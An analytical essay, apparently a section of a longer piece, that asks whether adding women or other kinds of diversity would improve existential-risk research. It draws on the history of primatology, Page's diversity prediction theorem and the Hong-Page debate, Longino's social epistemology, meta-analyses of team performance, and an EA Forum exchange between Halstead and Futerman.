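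A woman and a man can also get different results from the same data for reasons other than their sex. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), separate runs of AI analysts frequently disagreed about whether the data supported a hypothesis.

Evidence can also bring analysts closer to agreement. In another many-team project, on whether religious people report greater well-being, the share of teams that thought the hypothesis likely rose from 74 per cent before they saw the data to 95 per cent afterwards, according to *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*.

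Borjas and Breznau compared people by their views on immigration rather than by sex. Gender could affect answers in the way they describe only if women and men in a field started with different beliefs about the question and the data were weak enough for those beliefs to influence the results.

### The case of primatology

People often cite primatology as a science that women corrected. Around 1960, Sherwood Washburn and Irven DeVore described baboon troops as built around a few dominant males, who kept order and defended the females and young. Later researchers found that in many monkey species the females are the stable core of the group. They stay for life and inherit their rank from their mothers, while males move between groups.

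Women did much of this later work. A chapter in Bleier's collection *Feminist Approaches to Science* (1988) calls the change a feminist scientific revolution and credits the experiences and world views that white women brought to the field. Haraway's *Primate Visions* (1989) has chapters on several of these women, including Jeanne Altmann and Sarah Blaffer Hrdy. But many primatologists rejected her history of the field, and there are at least three other explanations for the change.

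**New methods.** Observers who write down whatever catches their attention will record many fights between large males and few quiet exchanges between females. In 1974 Altmann recommended watching each animal in turn for a fixed time, whatever it was doing. Both men and women would have learned more about females by using this method. Because Altmann is a woman, it is hard to separate the effect of the method from the effect of women entering the field, although a man could have proposed the same rule.

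A mostly male field could discover the importance of females in monkey troops if it watched for long enough. Someone who watches a troop for a few months sees which male is winning fights that season, but it takes years to see a daughter grow up and take a rank next to her mother's. Japanese researchers, nearly all of them men, began following individual monkeys around 1950, and by 1958 they had described how rank passes from mother to daughter.

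**Evolutionary theory.** In the 1960s and early 1970s, William Hamilton and Robert Trivers encouraged biologists to ask how each animal's behaviour helps its genes spread, rather than how it benefits the group. Biologists then had to explain what females gained from their choice of mates and their rivalries. Hrdy applied this reasoning to langurs, a group of Asian monkeys whose males sometimes kill infants after taking over a troop. She suggested that females mate with several males partly so that none of them can be sure an infant isn't his.

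Two men produced much of that theory, but women also changed it. Hoquet's *Is Sociobiology Amendable?* describes how feminist and Darwinian women biologists challenged the standard account of sexual selection, the part of evolutionary theory about competition for mates.

The order of events gives some support to the view that women mattered. Thelma Rowell reported in the 1960s that she could find no clear male hierarchy among baboons in a Ugandan forest, and that older females decided where the troop went. Her reports came before Altmann's paper on methods and Trivers's main work on the sexes. But DeVore had watched baboons on open savannah, so his baboons may have behaved differently from hers.

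A better test is to compare fields that had some of these influences but not others. If long fieldwork and evolutionary theory were enough to change ideas about females, those ideas should have changed just as quickly in branches of zoology with few women. For similar reasons, a conference described in the Wenner-Gren Foundation's *Changing Images of Primate Societies* compared primatology with neighbouring disciplines and looked at differences between national traditions. With so few cases and so many differences between them, nobody can say precisely how much each influence contributed.

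The field's success may also be part of the reason women entered it. The Persistent reports that women now make up 50 to 60 per cent of primatologists, and that many followed the example of Jane Goodall and other well-known women.

### Which effect is likeliest in existential-risk research?

Medicine is a poor guide to existential-risk research in one important respect. Some women study women's diseases because they, or people close to them, may get those diseases. Extinction would kill everyone, so existential-risk research has no equivalent of a neglected women's disease. Women's experience could still improve the design of some studies, as in the pandemic model example.

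Existential-risk researchers also get little feedback from outcomes. Doctors can count side effects, and primatologists can watch the troop again, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against a record of past extinctions. A mistake could therefore last much longer than in medicine, and prior beliefs can influence the answer more. But women and men in effective altruism differ only modestly in their priorities, so adding women would be an unreliable way to add different beliefs.

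However, researchers in the field are unusually free to choose their questions. They aren't tied to particular patients or datasets, so they can choose whether to study AI or volcanoes, and whether to study how to prevent a disaster or how to recover from one. Of the three effects, a change in which questions get studied is therefore the most likely. Women and men who apply to MATS also differ in their research interests, which supports this.

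The direct effect might be small. Suppose 20 per cent of the men in the field study what makes societies vulnerable to disaster, and women are 35 per cent more likely to do so, as with the patents. If women went from a quarter of researchers to half, the share of all researchers studying that topic would rise from about 22 to 23.5 per cent.

The effect could be larger if men also changed their topics, as they did at the universities that admitted women. But those men had new students to teach and new experimental subjects, and a research institute may have neither. The effect could be smaller if the women adapted to the field. Javdani cites a study of Italian economists in which women's research topics became more like men's as women's share of the profession rose.

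The patent results suggest that seniority would matter a great deal. Nearly all MATS mentors in 2023–24 were men, so women joining as trainees would mostly have worked for men. Adding female mentors and grantmakers would probably change the field's questions more than adding the same number of female trainees.

New questions would change which risks the field ranks highest only if the answers showed that a danger was greater or smaller than researchers had thought.

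## Does a demographically mixed group reason better?

A group benefits from variety when its members make different mistakes, or get stuck in different places, and then listen to each other. Gender is only a weak guide to whether members will do this. Studies of real teams find that the mix of men and women makes very little difference to performance on average, but most of these studies measure things like profits, ratings or citations rather than whether a team overlooked something.

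### When mistakes cancel out

The clearest argument for variety is a piece of arithmetic. As Page explains in *Making the Difference* (2007), whenever a group averages its members' estimates:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

Variance is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average, so it measures how much the members disagree. The equation holds for any set of numbers. Each member's error is the gap between their estimate and the group's average, plus the gap between that average and the truth. If you square these errors and average them, you get the variance plus the group's squared error. The cross term from squaring is zero because the gaps between the estimates and their average add up to zero.

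Suppose three men estimate how many weeks a city's hospitals could stay open in a pandemic. The true answer is 20, but the men forget that many nurses will have children at home, so they say 30, 32 and 34. The table shows what happens if a woman replaces the man who said 34.

| Third estimate | Group's average | Members' average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
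| 34 (the original man) | 32 | 146.7 | 2.7 | 144 |
| 33 | 31.7 | 137.7 | 1.6 | 136.1 |
| 20 | 27.3 | 81.3 | 27.6 | 53.8 |
| 10 | 24 | 114.7 | 98.7 | 16 |
| 60 | 40.7 | 614.7 | 187.6 | 427.1 |

If she says 33, the group's estimate barely improves. If she says 10, the group's squared error falls from 144 to 16, even though she is as far from the truth as the man who said 30. She helps more than someone who gave the exact answer would, because her error offsets the men's.

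But if she says 60, the members disagree even more and the group's estimate is much worse. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, stresses that a new estimate changes both the variance and the members' average error, so more disagreement doesn't guarantee a better answer.

A newcomer's gender matters to a group's accuracy only if it helps to predict her errors. Suppose the true value is 20, and in a large group the men estimate 30 on average and the women 28. Raising women's share from a quarter to a half would move the group's average from 29.5 to 29 and cut its squared error by about a tenth. If the women estimated 32 on average, the same change would increase the squared error by about a tenth. Nobody knows the true risk of extinction, so nobody can tell which case applies to estimates of it.

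Men can also disagree usefully among themselves. In one of Page's own examples, seven forecasters, who Page mentions were men, predicted the order in which American football teams would pick new players in 2005. Their average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their forecasts was 102.9, so the squared error of their combined forecast was 34.4, compared with 75 for the best single forecaster.

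The exact equation holds only for squared errors. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that under many other measures of error, you can still expect the average answer to be more accurate than one picked at random. Both this weaker result and the equation assume that there is a true value. If two people disagree about how much future generations matter, neither result shows that averaging their answers gets closer to the truth.

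### Can a varied team beat the best individuals?

Page and the economist Lu Hong also made a bolder claim. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argue that a team picked at random from a large pool of able people can do better than a team of the best individuals. The best individuals tend to think alike, so they all get stuck in the same places. Page gives four conditions:

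- The problem is so hard that nobody always finds the best solution.
- Everyone in the pool has some skill at this kind of problem.
- Unless the team has already found the best solution, somebody in the pool can improve on what it has.
- The pool is large, and each team has more than a handful of members.

In an example adapted from Romaniega, four plans for a disaster are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Ash can turn the 25-point plan into the 50-point one, and the 75-point plan into the 100-point one. Blake can only get from 50 to 75, and Casey only from 25 to 50.

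Working alone from a randomly chosen plan, Ash averages 75 points, while Blake and Casey each average 68.75. Two people with Ash's skills who start from the worst plan will stop at 50. Ash and Blake together reach 100 from any starting point, because Blake can make progress where Ash is stuck. Ash and Casey do no better than Ash alone, even though Casey is as able as Blake and also differs from Ash.

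The theorem is not about gender. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that "diversity" in this work meant different ways of representing and attacking a problem, not necessarily differences in race, gender or age. Page thinks demographic differences and differences in problem-solving often go together, because people's training, values and experiences shape how they approach problems. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

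The mathematician Abigail Thompson challenged the theorem itself in 2014. Her paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* gives a counterexample in which two solutions are equally good. One member can swap the first for the second, which satisfies Hong and Page's assumptions, but the team never gets closer to the best solution. Ruling out ties fixes the problem.

Thompson argues that the corrected theorem is trivial. Suppose six problem-solvers are each matched to one face of a die. To pick the random team, you throw the die 50 times, so the team almost certainly includes all six. To pick the "best" team, you throw it 10,000 times and keep the best 50 results, which will almost certainly be 50 copies of the best solver. The copies all get stuck in the same places, so the random team does better, but no employer has to choose between a varied team and 50 copies of one person.

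Hong and Page had also run a computer simulation in which ten solvers picked at random from a pool of 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced that result. She then built teams that were as varied as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and found that they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that randomness explained the random team's success better than diversity did.

Some philosophers disagree. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends diversity as the explanation and says researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects Thompson's mathematical objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but calls her discussion of randomness valuable.

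Romaniega agrees with Thompson and offers a rival theorem in which the able team outperforms the varied one. This result also depends heavily on the model's assumptions, because one member of the varied team sometimes makes a plan worse, while the able team never does.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes, more moderately, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models don't give reliable evidence of when. That seems right, and the models fit existential-risk research especially poorly. Hong and Page assume that all members of a group agree on which of two solutions is better. Researchers who rank risks often disagree about this, either because they have different values or because nobody can check the answer.

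### Criticism from different starting points

The philosopher Helen Longino makes a case for variety that doesn't depend on either theorem. She thinks objectivity belongs to scientific communities rather than to individual scientists. Scientists rely on background assumptions when they interpret evidence, and people who all share an assumption are unlikely to notice it. If everyone in a field assumes that our descendants should settle other planets, for example, nobody is likely to ask why.

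The idea that knowledge depends on criticism is much older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that only open discussion can protect fallible people from seeing just one side of a question.

Longino adds conditions for when criticism works. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* lists four:

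- There are established places to publish criticism.
- Critics appeal to standards that the community shares.
- The community responds to criticism.
- Qualified people have equal intellectual authority.

Effective altruism has places for criticism, such as the EA Forum. The reporting since 2023 raises more doubt about how the community responds to criticism and who has authority. Gopalakrishnan took down her post about sexism after hostile replies, and Hesketh-Rowe described people deferring to high-status colleagues about AI risk. If these accounts are typical, the field could recruit many more women and still fail Longino's test.

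One problem with Longino's argument is that it seems to favour any neglected view, however bad. In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks quotes Longino as saying that dissenting voices "must be cultivated", and asks whether that includes racist and sexist scientists. Many philosophers answer that such scientists ignore their critics, so the community may ignore them. Hicks replies that some of these scientists could claim to respond to critics. Hicks would rather exclude them because their views are morally wrong.

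If Hicks is right, a community can't decide whom to include just by asking who would improve its reasoning. Freedman (2009) makes a related objection in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*. She accepts that Longino gives a good reason to want diversity in science, but argues that the reason is political rather than about gaining knowledge.

### What studies of teams have found

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest review of the evidence, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, which combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, including many in Chinese. A correlation of 1 would mean that diversity perfectly predicted performance, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The last column shows the range where they expect about 80 per cent of the true correlations to fall.

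| Kind of diversity | Examples | Average correlation | Range for individual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age, ethnicity | 0.014 | −0.178 to 0.205 |
| Cognitive | Education, personality, values | 0.020 | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related | Role, time in the organisation | 0.042 | −0.150 to 0.233 |

All three average correlations are tiny. If diversity and performance both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.014 would give a team with above-average demographic diversity about a 50.4 per cent chance of above-average performance. For job-related diversity, the chance would be about 51.3 per cent.

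Gender diversity on its own also had a small positive correlation with team performance. Wallrich and colleagues suspect this is because organisations that hire both men and women make better use of the available talent. If so, mixed teams do better because their members are more able, whether or not they think differently from each other.

Diversity seems to matter a little more in research and development teams, where the average correlation was 0.058, than in other teams, where it was 0.020. But job-related diversity accounted for most of that difference, and demographic diversity was no more useful in research or creative work than elsewhere.

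The figure for demographic diversity may even be slightly too high, because Wallrich and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the expected clearly negative results had appeared in the literature. But the correlation was somewhat higher, at about 0.025, when they used only objective measures of performance.

Nearly half of the results came from management teams, whose work is very different from estimating the risk of extinction. The wide ranges in the table suggest that diversity helps some teams and harms others. Wallrich and colleagues wanted to test whether diversity helps more where members feel safe to speak up, but too few studies had recorded this. They found a more positive link in countries where people are less willing to accept large differences in power. That fits Longino's condition about equal authority, although countries differ in many other ways.

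Diversity can also make it harder to work together. *It's about the process, not the product*, a meta-analysis covering 38,304 teams, found that members of demographically diverse teams were more likely to sort each other into "us" and "them". *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* notes that diversity may work better when a team has no "fault lines", where several differences split people into the same groups. An AI safety team could easily develop one, because among MATS applicants, men were more interested in how models work internally and women in governance. A mixed team might therefore divide by gender and subject at once.

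Studies of scientists are closer to this case, and their results are more favourable to mixed groups. Yang, Tian and colleagues (*Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, 2022) found that mixed teams in medical research wrote more novel and more highly cited papers than all-male or all-female teams. The advantage was larger in teams with more equal numbers of men and women, and it appeared across 45 subfields of medicine. In ecology, Campbell, Mehtani and colleagues (*Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science*, 2013) found that papers by mixed teams received 34 per cent more citations.

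The mix of men and women may not have caused these advantages. Yang and colleagues tested whether mixed teams simply had better scientists by comparing papers by the same researcher, and the advantage remained. But a researcher might recruit a wider range of colleagues for an ambitious project than for a routine one, and the ambitious paper would be more novel whoever worked on it. Yang and colleagues call gender balance a "correlate" of novel and influential work.

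Other research is less consistent. The review *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* describes a study in which the link between a team's gender mix and its performance disappeared after the researchers accounted for members' individual abilities. *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* reports that earlier studies of group creativity had found positive effects, negative effects and no effect.

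Citation counts also measure how much other researchers use a paper, not whether it is right. For example, Bostrom's papers defining existential risk are heavily cited, but Cremer and Kemp think the field went wrong with that definition.

### Whose differences count?

Existential-risk researchers argued about diversity after 18 of them signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* in 2023. John Halstead, who has worked on climate risk within EA, objected in the comments that every appeal to diversity he had seen on the EA Forum was really an appeal to merge EA into left-wing movements.

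The statement said that "differences are a strength". Halstead replied that this would mean recruiting more homophobes, more Trump supporters and more people who want China to invade Taiwan. He said the signatories didn't want that, so they needed to specify which differences they valued and why. He also thought that making EA more like other movements would reduce variety in the world, because he estimated that EA is under 1 per cent of all movements that try to do good.

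Gideon Futerman, the statement's main author, answered that it was about existential-risk research rather than EA, and was mostly a call for more variety in methods and assumptions. Futerman agreed that the field should keep out racists and that deciding where to draw the line would be hard, but argued that this difficulty is no reason to give up on variety altogether.

Another reader asked how the field could attract conservatives. Futerman suggested studying existential risk using the ideas of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative thinker, but doubted that a simple left-right division was very useful.

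Halstead was right to ask for a standard, and Page offers one, which is that diversity should be "relevant" to the task. A tattooed skateboarder might help a firm that designs tennis shoes, but he probably won't help a firm that trades in complex financial products if he gave up mathematics as a child. By the same standard, an existential-risk centre should ask what a new researcher would notice or try that its present staff would not. Being a woman or a conservative does not guarantee that a researcher would contribute something new in this way.

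Politics is a more obvious imbalance than gender if the worry is that everyone shares the same assumptions. In the 2024 EA Survey, respondents on the left outnumbered those on the right by nearly 16 to 1, while men outnumbered women by 2.6 to 1. Anyone who supports recruiting women only because they might think differently should be at least as interested in recruiting conservatives. The case for treating women fairly is separate, because it doesn't depend on what they think.

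The two also disagreed about hiring. Halstead opposes favouring applicants because of their demographic group, and he dismissed the idea that unconscious bias explains the field's make-up. He said that any bias on the hiring panels he knew was openly against the typical effective altruist. The similar pass rates of women and men at MATS give him limited support. Futerman replied that the field could become more varied without lowering its standards, for instance by mentoring people, advertising jobs more widely and funding work in more countries.

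A third participant suggested a compromise. They argued that if two applicants do equally well and one had far fewer opportunities, that person is probably the more able, because they had to achieve more on their own. This argument is about ability rather than viewpoint, and it applies to a man from a poor family as much as to a woman.

### Comparing the remedies

The best remedy depends on what is causing the blind spots. Recruiting women makes most sense if able women stay away or keep quiet because of how the field treats them. It also gives employers more good candidates to choose from. But a centre that mainly wants its estimates challenged could simply look for someone who disagrees with them.

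Recruiting from other disciplines has somewhat better support, since job-related diversity had the strongest link with performance, especially in research. *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes* (Specht and Crowston, 2022) examined 22 scientific working groups. The more diverse groups published more and were cited more, apparently because they drew on a wider range of fields. Their members were less satisfied and thought their groups less effective, but a better gender balance countered this. Recruiting women and recruiting from other disciplines may therefore work best together.

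Futerman gave an example of what another discipline might have contributed. If the field had actively discussed both AI and geoengineering (large-scale attempts to cool the planet), Futerman thinks its members would have considered much earlier whether to pause the development of advanced AI. Nobody can test that guess, but it identifies a specific idea that the field may have been slow to consider. Futerman attributes the delay to a lack of discussion across disciplines rather than to a lack of women.

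New recruits still need relevant skills. Page warns that a group of anthropologists and economists working in a physics laboratory won't discover cold fusion.

There is less evidence for recruiting people with different politics. Wallrich and colleagues found no clear link between a team's diversity of values and its performance. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which differences in personality, values and culture were associated with more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) but not with better performance. But those teams weren't trying to find flaws in their own assumptions, and some conflict may be worth having for that purpose.

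A quicker option is to pay outsiders to criticise particular claims. Page describes consultants and visiting university committees as "paid dissenters", who needn't be cleverer than the staff as long as they are competent and think differently. Halstead trusts a report more if the funder has paid experts to review it, and he thinks paid reviews published with the report would probably be more valuable than ordinary peer review.

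Paid critics can test the field's most important arguments without waiting years for its membership to change. But they can only criticise work that exists, so they may not notice a question that nobody has asked. They also have a reason to be gentle if the funder who hires them supports the work they are reviewing. A centre could reduce that problem by letting critics publish without its approval and replying to them in public.

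Futerman also suggested choosing grants by lottery from all proposals that meet a certain standard. Unlike the other remedies, this would directly weaken the influence of a few funders' tastes. It would help only if funders were already receiving varied proposals and the standard didn't exclude them.

Researchers could consult the public, as Cremer and Kemp propose. A panel of randomly chosen citizens would have about as many women as men, and would also vary in class, age, religion and politics. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used Hong and Page's theorem to argue that large, inclusive groups make better decisions. Romaniega replies that the theorem doesn't support that conclusion, partly because real citizens don't all want the same outcome.

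That objection matters less if the panel's job is to weigh competing values rather than to find a correct answer. Ordinary people have no special knowledge of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Page makes a similar point about a car company's engineers, who can together predict which of two designs will last longer but not what customers will want. In the debate over the statement, Halstead asked what a supporter of radical democracy would do if most people rejected climate science, and Futerman admitted not having resolved the tension between democracy and expertise.

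Researchers could avoid some of that tension by asking the panel only about values. They might present several possible probabilities of extinction and ask how much spending or surveillance the panelists would accept to reduce each one.
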